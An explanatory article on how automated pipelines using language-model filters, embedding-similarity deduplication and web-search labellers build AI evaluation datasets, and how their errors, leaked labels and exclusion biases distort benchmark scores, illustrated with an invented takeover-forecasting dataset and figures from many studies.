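# Building evaluation datasets with language-model filters and web-search labellers: errors, leaked answers and audits

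## What an automated curation pipeline does and how it can fail

An evaluation dataset is a collection of tasks that researchers give an AI model to find out what it can do. Each task, or item, usually comes with a reference label, the answer that the dataset treats as correct. A program compares the model's answers with the reference labels, and the share of matches is the model's score. A benchmark is a dataset together with its scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists the people who rely on such scores: researchers and engineers comparing models, companies choosing which one to deploy, regulators, and journalists reporting on the state of AI.

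The scoring program cannot detect a wrong reference label, so it marks the true answer wrong and gives the point to a model that makes the same mistake as the label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that items with no single best answer may be acceptable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items, because a benchmark ranks models as if every label were correct. The same study found that reasoning errors in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, reappear in later benchmarks that borrow from it.

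People traditionally did the labelling. In *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons for using a model instead: human labelling is slow, costly and does not scale. For most tasks in their 9,700-item benchmark, built at the software company Atlassian, a language model wrote the labels, and human experts reviewed only some of the labels that an automatic check scored as doubtful.

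Automated pipelines appear to build datasets much faster and more cheaply than people can. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an existing test of image understanding with new pictures from the web. Its pipeline produced 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30, and the paper estimates that building a set of that size by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Model calls for *BenchMeUp* (2026), a system that builds software-engineering benchmarks from a written specification, cost $0.79 per item. *A2RBench* (2026) estimates that one hand-designed puzzle from ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, costs $25 to $50, and that each of its own generated tasks costs under two cents. These are the builders' own estimates, and a two-cent task may be worth less than an ARC puzzle, but the gap is too large for either caveat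 to account for it. A builder can also replace a $30 dataset whenever its facts go out of date or its questions leak into training data.

Automated curation leaves some errors in the dataset. When Liu and colleagues checked samples of their items by hand, 96% of the answers were correct. At that rate, the full set would contain about 230 wrong answers.

### Ten thousand companies, stage by stage

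Suppose a builder wants to test how well models forecast takeovers. The question for each company is whether another firm had acquired it by 1 January 2026. A tested model, meaning a model scored on the finished dataset, sees a short description of the company and must answer yes or no. Nothing in the description may date from after 1 January 2025, the cutoff date. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.)

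The candidate pool is the full set of entries before any filtering, in this case 10,000 company entries from a business directory. The builder wants software companies that were independent on the cutoff date, and only 2,000 entries fit. The rest are restaurants, consultancies, defunct firms, and software companies that had already been acquired.

A filter is any stage that keeps or drops each candidate. In this pipeline a language model reads every description and judges whether the company fits. A model that filters, rewrites or labels items during construction is a curator model. All 10,000 entries go in and 2,600 come out:

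| | Filter keeps | Filter drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs in the dataset | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Does not belong | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the candidate pool that has the property sought, here 20%. Precision is the share of kept companies that are suitable, here 1,800 of 2,600, or 69%. Recall is the share of suitable companies that the filter keeps, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The filter classified 9,000 of the 10,000 entries correctly, but almost a third of the companies it kept are unsuitable. This is because the base rate is low. The filter wrongly keeps only one unsuitable company in ten, but the pool contains 8,000 of them. With the same error rates, precision would be 90% if half the companies in the pool were suitable.

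A pipeline can also have similar precision on two datasets but very different recall. In *CuratorMAS*, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested an automated system that flags bad items, mainly in training data, on two sets with known labelling errors. Among 3,000 images, about 40% of them mislabelled, 74% of the system's flags were right and it found 96% of the errors. Among 3,000 news texts, about 20% of them mislabelled, 76% of its flags were right but it found only 54% of the errors, a difference that checking only the flagged items would not have revealed.

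The pipeline next removes near-duplicates from the 2,600 remaining companies. A directory may list one firm under both an old name and a new one, and that firm would then count twice in every score. Exact text matching would miss such a pair because the wording differs. A model therefore turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The builder sets a threshold, say 0.9, and drops one of any two companies whose descriptions have a similarity above it. Suppose this removes 200 companies and leaves 2,400. The share removed varies a good deal with the material. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), this stage removed 104 of the 790 corporate-finance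 questions that had passed verification, but only 33 of 1,003 questions on machine learning.

None of the 2,400 companies has a reference label yet, so a web labeller looks up each one. The labeller is a model that searches the web, reads pages and returns a label. The builder discards the 60 companies it cannot settle, which leaves 2,340 labelled items. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that a person needed 13 minutes on average to establish the answer to one forecasting question, even with AI assistance. At that pace, a person would need 520 hours to label 2,400 companies.

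Many of the 2,340 items are too easy. Most companies stay independent in any given year, so a model that always answers "no" does well. The builder therefore applies a difficulty screen, running a few current models on the set and keeping the 600 items they answer wrongly.

A person then audits the set by independently looking up the answers to a random 100 of the 600 items, the audit sample, and finds five wrong labels. That suggests an error rate of roughly 5%, or about 30 wrong labels in the whole set. The builder corrects the five, which leaves around 25 among the 500 unchecked items.

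After release, people who saw none of the earlier stages run their own models on the 600 descriptions and labels and report scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to look into how a benchmark's builders made and validated it, and to inspect test items by hand where possible. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

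Bosse and colleagues' pipeline has most of these stages. They started from 2,500 texts, mainly news articles, from which models with web access drafted 14,073 forecasting questions. Other models then judged each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could later look up the answer. To remove duplicates, the researchers grouped questions by embedding, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, and a language model confirmed which were duplicates. About 11% of the questions, 1,499 in all, remained. Web-searching models supplied the answers, and an expert who checked a random 100 found four errors. The researchers had also planned to drop questions that a simple forecaster rated below 2% or above 98% likely, but kept them because there were so few.

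Building the dataset is only the first of five stages that produce a benchmark score, according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026). The others are writing the prompts, running the model, extracting and scoring its answers, and aggregating the results. The researchers studied eight cybersecurity benchmarks and confirmed 238 wrong reference labels in them. A single choice in one of the stages could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. When the researchers standardised these choices, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

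### Four failures

Mistakes in the curation pipeline can cause four kinds of error in the finished dataset: a valid item dropped, an invalid item kept, a wrong label or a leaked label.

Two rival companies sell appointment software to dentists and describe it in nearly the same words. Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so the near-duplicate stage treats them as one firm and removes a valid item. The released dataset holds no trace of this error, so even a perfect audit of the 600 final items would miss it. An auditor would find it only by checking the rejected items. Such losses would probably be uneven, because companies in crowded markets tend to describe themselves alike. Those markets would lose a larger share of their items than others, so the dataset would not only shrink, but its scores would also represent a different population from the one the builder intended.

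The opposite error is keeping an invalid item. For example, the founders of another software company sold it in 2019, but its directory entry does not mention the sale, so the language-model filter lets the item through. The question was settled years before the cutoff date, which leaves nothing to forecast. Later stages sometimes catch such items. In *BenchMeUp*, the model that constructs each item can reject a candidate that an earlier search model accepted, and must then document the evidence.

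Suppose a competitor bought a small maker of logistics software in November 2025 and announced the deal only in a regional trade paper. The web labeller searches for news of a takeover, finds none, and wrongly returns "no". Missing database entries cause the same problem. In *VCBench*, a set of 9,000 startup founders' profiles for predicting success, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) note that an empty acquisition field may mean that no sale took place or that the record is incomplete. They filled a gap from a second source only where the match was clear.

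A leaked label is a reference label that a tested model can obtain without doing the task the dataset is meant to measure. Suppose the builder fetches the company descriptions from the web today, and one of them now calls the firm "a subsidiary of" a larger one. A model can infer the label "yes" from that description without forecasting anything. Checking labels for truth would not expose the item, because its label is correct. *DIALECTIC* (2026), a system for evaluating startups, guards against this kind of leak with dated database snapshots and archived copies of company websites. Labels can also leak through a tested model's memory or its own web searches.

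### Random and systematic errors

How much damage a given number of errors does depends on where they fall. Random errors have no connection with what any particular model answers. For yes/no labels the effect is easy to work out. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is a will score, on average,

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The first term covers items where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong and therefore agree. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that is actually right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that is actually right 80% of the time scores 77%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them narrows from ten points to nine, but the better model still scores higher.

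In one simulation, random labelling errors changed model rankings only slightly. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of model safety across countries, uses an automatic judge to label models' responses. The simulation flipped those labels at random 1,000 times, at the observed rates of disagreement and at higher ones. The average rank correlations with the original ranking were between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The paper adds that this does not rule out systematic bias. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests in which a system must pick the right meaning of a word in context, also warns that once leading systems score within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels start to decide the order.

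Systematic labelling errors have a common cause, which may also lead some tested models to make the same mistakes. Suppose the 25 wrong labels left in the company dataset all concern takeovers that the web labeller missed because only regional papers reported them. Model A answers all 25 items correctly, while model B, which also lacks this information, gives the same wrong answers as the labels. On the other 575 items, A gives 335 correct answers and B gives 320. A has therefore answered 360 of the 600 items correctly and B 320, but the published scores will be 335 for A and 345 for B. Wrong labels on about 4% of the items have turned A's lead of 40 into a deficit of ten.

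Automated pipelines seem especially prone to systematic errors, because a single curator model has the same blind spot on every item, whereas a group of human labellers would make somewhat different mistakes. Using several models only partly solves the problem. Bosse and colleagues had three agents vote on each answer and another model settle disagreements, but they warn that voting cannot eliminate failures the models share.

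In one fairly reassuring measurement, correcting wrong labels raised accuracy but changed the ranking of models only a little. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks whose builders had selected pictures that models get wrong. On a sample of 598 images, the best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points when the class that two judges had agreed on was also accepted as correct. This rise may be an underestimate, because the judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. On images from one of the benchmarks, ImageNet-Hard, the original and corrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.90, where 1 means identical order.

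## Language-model classifiers as filters

A language-model filter reads one candidate at a time and answers a question the builder has written about it in ordinary prose. The builder doesn't have to train a classifier first, and can switch from finding software companies to finding law firms by editing a few sentences.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 as a filter in building a dataset that tests whether chatbots favour one side when people ask for help writing about political issues. To cover issues that real users bring up, it started from 1.77 million prompts that people had typed into chatbots. Language detection and keyword rules, such as removing any prompt containing "python", cut these to 408,100. GPT-4 was then asked whether each remaining prompt related in any way to politics, political issues or political values. The instructions added that any controversial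 topic counted and that the answer must be yes or no. GPT-4 answered yes to 32,100 prompts.

The wording of the criterion matters most where a category has unclear boundaries. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) tested five open models on classifying websites, but first had to define a government website. An existing dataset included the site of the Louisiana Egg Commission, which a state agriculture department runs to inform consumers about eggs. Their initial definition covered only 69% of 200 sites sampled from that dataset, while a rewritten one covered 92%. The new definition included organisations that a government owns or largely controls, but required the site to serve citizens. Their prompt gave the models this definition in full, with one worked example and a warning not to rely too heavily on addresses ending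 in .gov.

The amount of text the model sees can matter even more. Bozzolan and colleagues asked models which country a website served. For sites with generic endings such as .com, the best model was right about 52% of the time when it saw only the address and about 90% of the time when it could open the page.

The builder also sets a pass mark, such as keeping every item that the model scores at 4 or above on a scale of 1 to 5. Raising the mark usually improves precision and lowers recall. In a yes/no filter, the wording of the question sets the pass mark. Röttger and colleagues counted prompts that their human annotators had called "borderline relevant" as relevant, to avoid narrowing the dataset too early. *RAIR* (2025), a benchmark on matching products to shoppers' searches, used different settings for different stages. Its filter for hard queries was set for high recall (82%, at 71%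 precision) because human checkers would remove the false positives later. Its filter for items that need a picture was set for high precision (80%) because the shop had enormous logs but limited annotator time.

A dataset builder can ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer. This helps only if the model's mistakes vary from run to run, and often they don't. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) had GPT-4o-mini decide whether two shop listings described the same product. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for 99% of the 200 pairs. Majority voting raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.969 to 0.974, at five times the cost.

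### How accurate the filters are

These filters do very well on clear-cut questions. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of text-generation research, used models to sort papers by topic. Pairs of researchers then checked 120 of the rejected papers, and both researchers agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two annotators each accepted at least 88% of what a model filter had kept, on every dataset they sampled. The filter was generally stricter than the annotators. Shrestha cites an earlier study of financial texts in which GPT-4 scored 68% at identifying relations between entities, compared with 39% for individual crowdworkers.

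Language-model classifiers also save human labour. On a single graphics processor, Bozzolan and colleagues' fastest model sorted 10,000 websites in about ten hours, and their most accurate model took 56 hours. Classifiers are used on a far larger scale to build training data. For *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025), a small model that had learned to imitate a larger one labelled 23.6 billion web documents, more than any human team could read, let alone judge by one set of criteria. The small model's agreement with reference annotators stayed within 3% of the larger model's.

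IssueBench validates its filter more carefully than most papers do. One author and a research assistant labelled 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the 408,100, and another author settled the 36 on which they disagreed. GPT-4, the model used as the filter, matched the settled labels on 94.7% of the prompts, slightly below the 96.4% on which the two people had agreed. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant prompts) was 0.89.

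Accuracy makes a filter like this one look better than it is, however, because only 15.5% of the sample was relevant or borderline. A filter that rejected every prompt would have scored 84.5%. GPT-4 also kept 7.9% of the full pool but at least 10.2% of the sample, the share it would have kept if all 53 of its errors there had been wrongful rejections. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Either the sample was unusually political, or the filter missed more relevant prompts in the full pool than the validation results indicate.

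Human labels are sometimes the source of error. Bozzolan and colleagues also tested models on website categories such as news, business or sport, using labels from Curlie, a directory that volunteers edit. They checked 150 sites by hand and found that Curlie's labels matched the full set of correct categories for only 45%, mostly because volunteers had left categories out. The researchers added missing categories with text-matching rules, which raised exact matches to 57%, and scored the models against the improved labels. The best model reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.71, which is the number of categories the two label sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Because over 40% of the improved labels were still incomplete or wrong, it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

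### A prompt that looked better on 117 pairs

Small changes in a prompt's wording affect these results. Röttger and colleagues tried five prompts on their 1,000 labelled examples. Macro F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 for GPT-4 and from 0.67 to 0.82 for the older GPT-3.5. A builder who had written only the worst of the five would have had no reason to suspect that another wording would do better.

Trying several prompts and keeping the best is sensible if they are compared on a fair sample. Shrestha noticed that GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to match two listings that had the same model number but different descriptions. A revised few-shot prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to treat shared codes as strong evidence. Shrestha tested it on 67 pairs that the model had previously got wrong and 50 control pairs. It fixed 28 of the errors and caused one new error among the controls.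 But on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914 and recall from 0.902 to 0.846, apparently because the model had come to depend too much on codes.

The small test already suggested that the revised prompt could add more errors than it fixed. The revised prompt broke one of 50 controls, a rate of 2%. The original prompt was right on 2,086 pairs in the full set, so the same rate would produce about 42 new errors, more than the 28 repairs. One broken control is weak evidence either way. More than half of the test's pairs were known failures, whereas the original prompt was wrong on only 108 pairs in the full set. A random sample of a few hundred pairs would have tested the revised prompt on a mix similar to the full set's.

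*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of 37 text-labelling tasks, found that models' labelling errors do not behave like random noise and can produce wrong scientific conclusions. It recommends that researchers fix the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. This advice also applies to dataset builders, because different filter prompts produce slightly different datasets.

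### When few candidates qualify

Suppose that only 500 of 10,000 candidates qualify, instead of the 2,000 in the takeover example. A filter with 90% recall keeps 450 of them. If it also wrongly keeps 5% of the 9,500 that don't qualify, it lets in 475 bad items. Precision is 450 out of 925, or 49%. In general, with recall r, base rate b and false-positive rate f (the share of unsuitable candidates that the filter keeps),

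precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

To reach 90% precision here, the filter could wrongly keep only 50 of the 9,500 unsuitable candidates, about one in 190. High precision is even harder to reach when the target is rarer. Mathematics, for example, makes up less than 0.5% of the web crawl behind *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. At a base rate of 0.5%, the filter without that improvement would have a precision of about 8%.

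Bozzolan and colleagues' largest experiment is close to the worked example. They used two models to look for pornographic sites among the 10,000 most popular websites, then checked a sample of the results by hand. Their counts imply that about 521 sites were pornographic, a base rate of 5%. The faster model, gpt-oss:20b, classified an estimated 98.7% of sites correctly, but roughly 17% of the 583 it flagged were not pornographic. The slower muse-glimmer:30b was less than one percentage point more accurate, at 99.6%, but its precision was about 12 points higher, because only about 5% of the sites it flagged were not pornographic.

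A classifier's score on a balanced test set is a poor guide to its performance on a pool where one class is much more common. Half of Shrestha's pairs were true matches, and the F1 was 0.948. Another study used the same product listings, but with about eight non-matches for every match, and reported an F1 of 0.849. Shrestha thinks the difference in mix is the likely reason for the gap.

A first pass that takes little compute can raise the base rate before the main filter runs, as the keyword rules did for IssueBench. A builder can also send only the items that pass the main filter to a better model. Bozzolan and colleagues estimated that running gpt-oss:20b on everything and muse-glimmer:30b on what it flagged would take 14 hours instead of 56. Among the sites they had checked by hand, the second model would remove 63 of the first one's false positives, but also ten sites the first had correctly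 flagged.

### Several filters in a row

Most pipelines have more than one filter, and an item must pass them all. Bosse and colleagues' forecasting questions, for example, had to pass several. Each filter wrongly rejects some valid items. If three filters each have 90% recall and err independently, 73% of valid items pass all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five such filters, 59% do.

The main concern with combining filters is that their errors may not be independent. The table shows the results of applying three filters, each with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, to the pool of 500 valid and 9,500 invalid candidates. In the third row, half of each filter's errors fall on items that all three misjudge, and the rest are independent.

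| | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Three filters, independent errors | 365 | 1 | over 99% |
| Three filters, half of errors shared | 404 | 238 | 63% |
| Three filters, all errors shared | 450 | 475 | 49% |

Correlated errors therefore reduce the loss of valid items, because the first filter has already removed many of those that the later filters would wrongly reject. But they also let more bad items through, which the three filters were meant to prevent. The chain would remove practically every bad item if the errors were independent, but it lets 238 through when half the errors are shared.

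A majority vote has the same weakness. If an item needed only two passes out of three, independent filters would keep 486 valid items and 69 invalid ones, more valid and fewer invalid than a single filter keeps, but filters that shared all their errors would keep the same items as a single filter.

Models do share errors, to a surprising degree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language-model judges on 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula turns this into a number of effectively independent votes:

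k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For this panel it gives 2.18 votes.

Picking better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, as do models with characteristics in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These studies tested judging and answering, not filtering, but filtering requires the same kind of judgement, so filter errors are probably correlated too. A chain of three prompts to one model probably belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the second row.

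In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) measured how many good items a strict chain of filters rejects. Their benchmark tests search systems on financial, legal and patent documents. One filter screened facts taken from the documents, and another screened the questions that a model wrote from those facts, rejecting any question that failed one of five checks. Eight researchers then judged 240 items from each stage, half of them passes and half rejections. They found that 51 of the 120 rejected facts and 59 of the 120 rejected questions were fine. The filters let through few bad items, eight among the 120 facts that passed and 12 among the 120 questions that passed.

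Cho and Lee defend losing some valid questions in order to remove flawed ones, arguing that a flawed question damages an evaluation directly while the loss of a valid one does not. This is mostly right for questions that a model writes, because the pipeline can write more. The argument is weaker for a fixed pool of real companies or events, where discarded items can't be replaced. In both cases, it also depends on the lost items resembling the ones that remain.

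### Bias by exclusion

The suitable items that a filter keeps often don't resemble the full set of suitable items. In the invented takeover dataset, the filter kept 1,800 of the 2,000 suitable software companies, a recall of 90%. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 have English descriptions and 500 do not, and that recall is 96% for the first group and 72% for the second. The filter then keeps 1,440 companies from the first group and 360 from the second, so companies without English descriptions fall from 25% of the suitable companies to 20% of those it keeps.

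Now give every surviving item a correct label and score two models. Model A is right on 80% of the English items and 60% of the rest, so its true accuracy over all 2,000 companies is 75%. Model B is right on 75.5% of both groups. On the filtered set A scores 76% and B still scores 75.5%, and the worse model has taken the lead without a single wrong label. The size of the shift is

Cov(r, s) / r̄,

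where r is the chance that the filter keeps a given valid item, s is the chance that the tested model answers it correctly, r̄ is the average recall, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far r and s rise and fall together. If the filter loses items at random, the covariance is zero and only the dataset's size suffers. The trouble starts when the filter and the tested model find the same items hard. That seems likely when both are language models with similar training.

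There is some direct evidence of uneven recall. Given only a site's address, Bozzolan and colleagues' models identified the country for most sites, but for only about half of those with generic endings. In their dataset, 70% of Chinese sites have generic endings, compared with 6% of Indian sites, so a filter that saw only addresses would probably lose far more of the Chinese sites. A filter can also wrongly accept obscure items. When Shrestha had GPT-4o-mini look for listings with the wrong manufacturer, it mostly erred by accepting unfamiliar publishers as plausible, so the wrong labels it missed were concentrated among little-known firms.

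Some dataset builders deliberately leave out obscure entries. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents MACE, a benchmark of factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. For five of its six subject areas, the researchers drew 33,519 awards, offices, countries, rivers and languages from the public database Wikidata. Two automatic filters, neither of them a language model, removed 92.4% of these. The first kept entries with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views in a year, up to 5,000 per area, which left 16,907. The second applied rules about the quality of the records and reduced the set to 2,546. For example, an award had to have one winner a year and no gaps, and a language could not be linked to more than six countries, which excluded English.

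MACE's popularity filter removed obscure entities because models could not reasonably be expected to know them. This is defensible for MACE, which compares a model's confidence across questions with different numbers of answers, because questions that no model can answer would add little to that comparison. But the filter selects for what models already know, so accuracy on the remaining questions is a poor measure of how well a model knows rivers or awards in general. Using the same filter in a test of factual knowledge would remove much of what the test was meant to measure.

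A filter can also exclude items for being hard. DatBench, from *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI, 2026), is a cleaned-up collection of 33 existing datasets of questions about images. Its builders ran 27 small models, with one to ten billion parameters, and flagged every item that all of them got wrong. GPT-5.2 then checked each flagged item against its reference label, and the builders discarded those it classified as ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. This removed 3,560 of the 4,153 flagged items on spatial reasoning, or 42% of all items in that category. In MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions from many disciplines, it removed 420 of 855 flagged items, or 24% of the set.

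Many of those items were surely bad. Much of the spatial set consists of driving and surveillance images, and the judge called about half of the items it rejected from that set too blurred to answer. The MMMU-Pro figure is harder to accept, because the judge may mistake a valid specialist question that 27 models got wrong for a defective one. DatologyAI concedes that this may sometimes happen and accepts that the policy may remove some valid hard items. It had more data than it needed, and it reserves up to a fifth of the smaller version of DatBench for unsolved items that the judge approved.

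That reserve keeps some hard questions in the set, but it cannot restore the ones the judge misread. If a quarter of the 420 rejected MMMU-Pro items were sound, the filter removed 105 of the 540 valid questions that no model could answer, nearly one in five. The judge received only questions that every model had failed, so each mistaken rejection made the test easier. An item with a wrong label escaped inspection if even one of the 27 models gave the same wrong answer. Difficulty screens have the reverse problem because they keep the items that models fail, including a large share of those with wrong labels. Only a human check of a random sample of the rejected items would show how many of the 420 were sound.

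## Embedding-similarity thresholds

A language-model filter reads one item at a time, so it can let the same item through twice. If 30 of 600 items repeat a single question, getting that one question right raises a model's score by five percentage points. A builder could ask a language model to compare every item with every other, but the 2,600 companies in the takeover example form 3.4 million pairs. Comparing embeddings takes only arithmetic, so a builder can do it for every pair.

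The usual procedure has five steps:

1. An embedding model computes an embedding of each item, often about a thousand numbers long.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. It links each pair whose similarity reaches a chosen threshold.
4. It groups the items into clusters, putting any two items that a chain of links connects into the same cluster.
5. It keeps one item from each cluster and drops the rest.

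For two embeddings u and v, each with n numbers, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the very short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on research-level mathematics problems that AI agents collected from 1,233 documents. Different documents often state the same open problem in slightly different words. The researchers embedded both the original wording and a longer, self-contained rewrite of each problem, and treated two problems as duplicates if the similarity between their original wordings or between their rewrites was above 0.9. When choosing which copy to keep, they preferred sources not found through Google and otherwise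 picked at random. The collection shrank from 20,835 problems to 14,056.

Builders can also use the same calculation to merge records of a single entity, such as the two directory entries of a renamed firm. A false match does more harm here, because the builder combines the records. If a builder merged the two rival makers of dental software from the earlier example, and a larger company had bought only one of them, the merged record would attribute that sale to both. The calculation can also find overlap with training data. A program compares each test item with training documents and doesn't need to form clusters, since one close match is enough to suggest that a tested model may have seen the question.

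The clustering step can group very different items. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between embeddings. In the worst case the angles add up, and A and C have a similarity of only 2(0.9)² − 1, or 0.62. With one more link, the similarity between the ends of the chain could be as low as 0.22. For example, a chain might run from booking software for dentists to software for clinics, then hair salons, then restaurants, and the program would keep only one of the four companies.

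A builder can avoid such chains by comparing each new item only with the items already kept. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this when generating new versions of maths word problems, accepting a version only if its similarity to the original and to every previously accepted version was at most 0.85. However, the result depends on the order of the items. If B comes first, the program drops both A and C, but if A comes first, it keeps A and C and drops B.

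### Similar items that are not duplicates

Suppose two arithmetic problems are identical except that a train covers 120 kilometres in two hours in one and 180 in the other. Their embeddings would probably be very close because almost all of the text is the same, but the answers are 60 and 90 kilometres an hour. Son and colleagues had a similar problem because questions from one paper often share long passages of background, which can make two distinct questions look alike.

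A specialised subject can have the same effect. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, compared cybersecurity tests with public training datasets and found that security texts tend to resemble one another by default. They suggest that this is because the texts share a technical vocabulary and because embedding models were trained on too little security material to make fine distinctions. For example, a test question about what security problem a developer might cause by comparing two strings with "==" had a similarity above 0.75 to a training question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript.

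Real duplicates can also score low, especially on measures based on shared wording, which many pipelines use instead of embeddings or alongside them. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes how the company removed duplicates from the later stages of training its Beam model by splitting each text into overlapping seven-character fragments and comparing texts by the Jaccard similarity of their fragments. The report acknowledges that paraphrases and translations can score low on this measure, as can a short question inside a much longer document.

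Embeddings match paraphrases to their originals better than word counts do. Singh and colleagues compared the original GSM8K problems with paraphrases and with GSM-Symbolic versions, which swap names and numbers and so usually change the answer. When they computed cosine similarity from word counts, the GSM-Symbolic versions tended to be closer to the originals than the paraphrases were. With embeddings, the paraphrases were closer.

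Even with embeddings, the similarity scores of duplicates and non-duplicates overlap. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits sentences into single claims for fact-checking and removes repeated claims. The claims that John Smith chaired a committee and that he approved a resolution can have a similarity of about 0.94. Two ways of attributing the same remark to the same speaker score between 0.93 and 0.95. A threshold low enough to remove all the repeated remarks will therefore also delete one of the facts about John Smith.

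### How builders choose a threshold

SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions, used a threshold of 0.77, and other builders have used thresholds as high as 0.92. The table lists four choices of threshold.

| | Threshold | Texts compared | How the builders arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weerawardhena and colleagues | 0.80 | Test questions and training data | Raised it to reduce false matches between security texts |
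| Singh and colleagues | 0.85 | Versions of maths word problems | Set it to keep only versions that differ clearly, using word counts |
| Son and colleagues | 0.90 | Research problems in mathematics | Inspected borderline pairs at several thresholds |
| Tran and colleagues | 0.92 | Single factual claims | Measured how many claims other thresholds would flag |

Inspecting borderline pairs is sensible, but it shows only that a threshold looks reasonable on those pairs. Son and colleagues' threshold removed 6,779 problems, about a third of the collection. If 10% of those removals were mistaken, the dataset lost almost 700 distinct problems. Estimating that rate would require checking a random sample of the removed problems, most of which may lie well above the borderline.

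Tran and colleagues tested four thresholds on 8,400 outputs. Lowering theirs from 0.92 to 0.80 raised the share of claims flagged as repeats by 10 to 11 percentage points, but many of the extra flags were distinct claims about one person, such as a birth year and the start of a reign. Raising it to 0.95 instead lowered the share by two to three points and missed some paraphrases. The researchers also report that only 0.1% of 200 flagged pairs they checked by hand were distinct claims. This is weak support for 0.92, because 0.1% of 200 is less than one pair and so cannot be an exact count.

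A threshold tuned for one embedding model may not suit another, because models spread their scores differently. Tran and colleagues measured the quality of a list of claims by averaging each claim's cosine similarity to its best match in a reference list. On the same texts, one alternative model gave scores 3.8 points lower on average than their usual model, and another gave scores 5.3 points higher. With a threshold of 0.92, shifts of that size could easily change which pairs count as duplicates.

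The practical effect of changing the embedding model varies. When Tran and colleagues used the higher-scoring model in their pipeline, the share of 100 test sentences that passed the pipeline's automatic checks, including one for repeated claims, fell from 90% to 45%. The quality of the final claims did not change, and they attribute the fall to a shift in calibration. With the lower-scoring model, the share of claims flagged as repeats changed by at most 0.4 points. A builder who changes embedding models should at least recheck borderline pairs.

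The right threshold also depends on which error is worse. Reflection removed a training sample if its Jaccard similarity was at least 0.95 to another training sample or at least 0.80 to an evaluation sample. Losing a few extra training samples does little harm, but a test question left in the training data could inflate a score. False matches do more harm when a test draws on a fixed pool of real companies or events.

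### Eight removal rules checked by hand

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how often such rules correctly identify training items that a developer should remove because they match a test question. The study covers 1.67 million items from 16 public collections of maths problems for training models, and 1,949 questions from six maths tests. An existing pipeline had already proposed 21,796 possible matches, using exact comparison, shared wording and embeddings.

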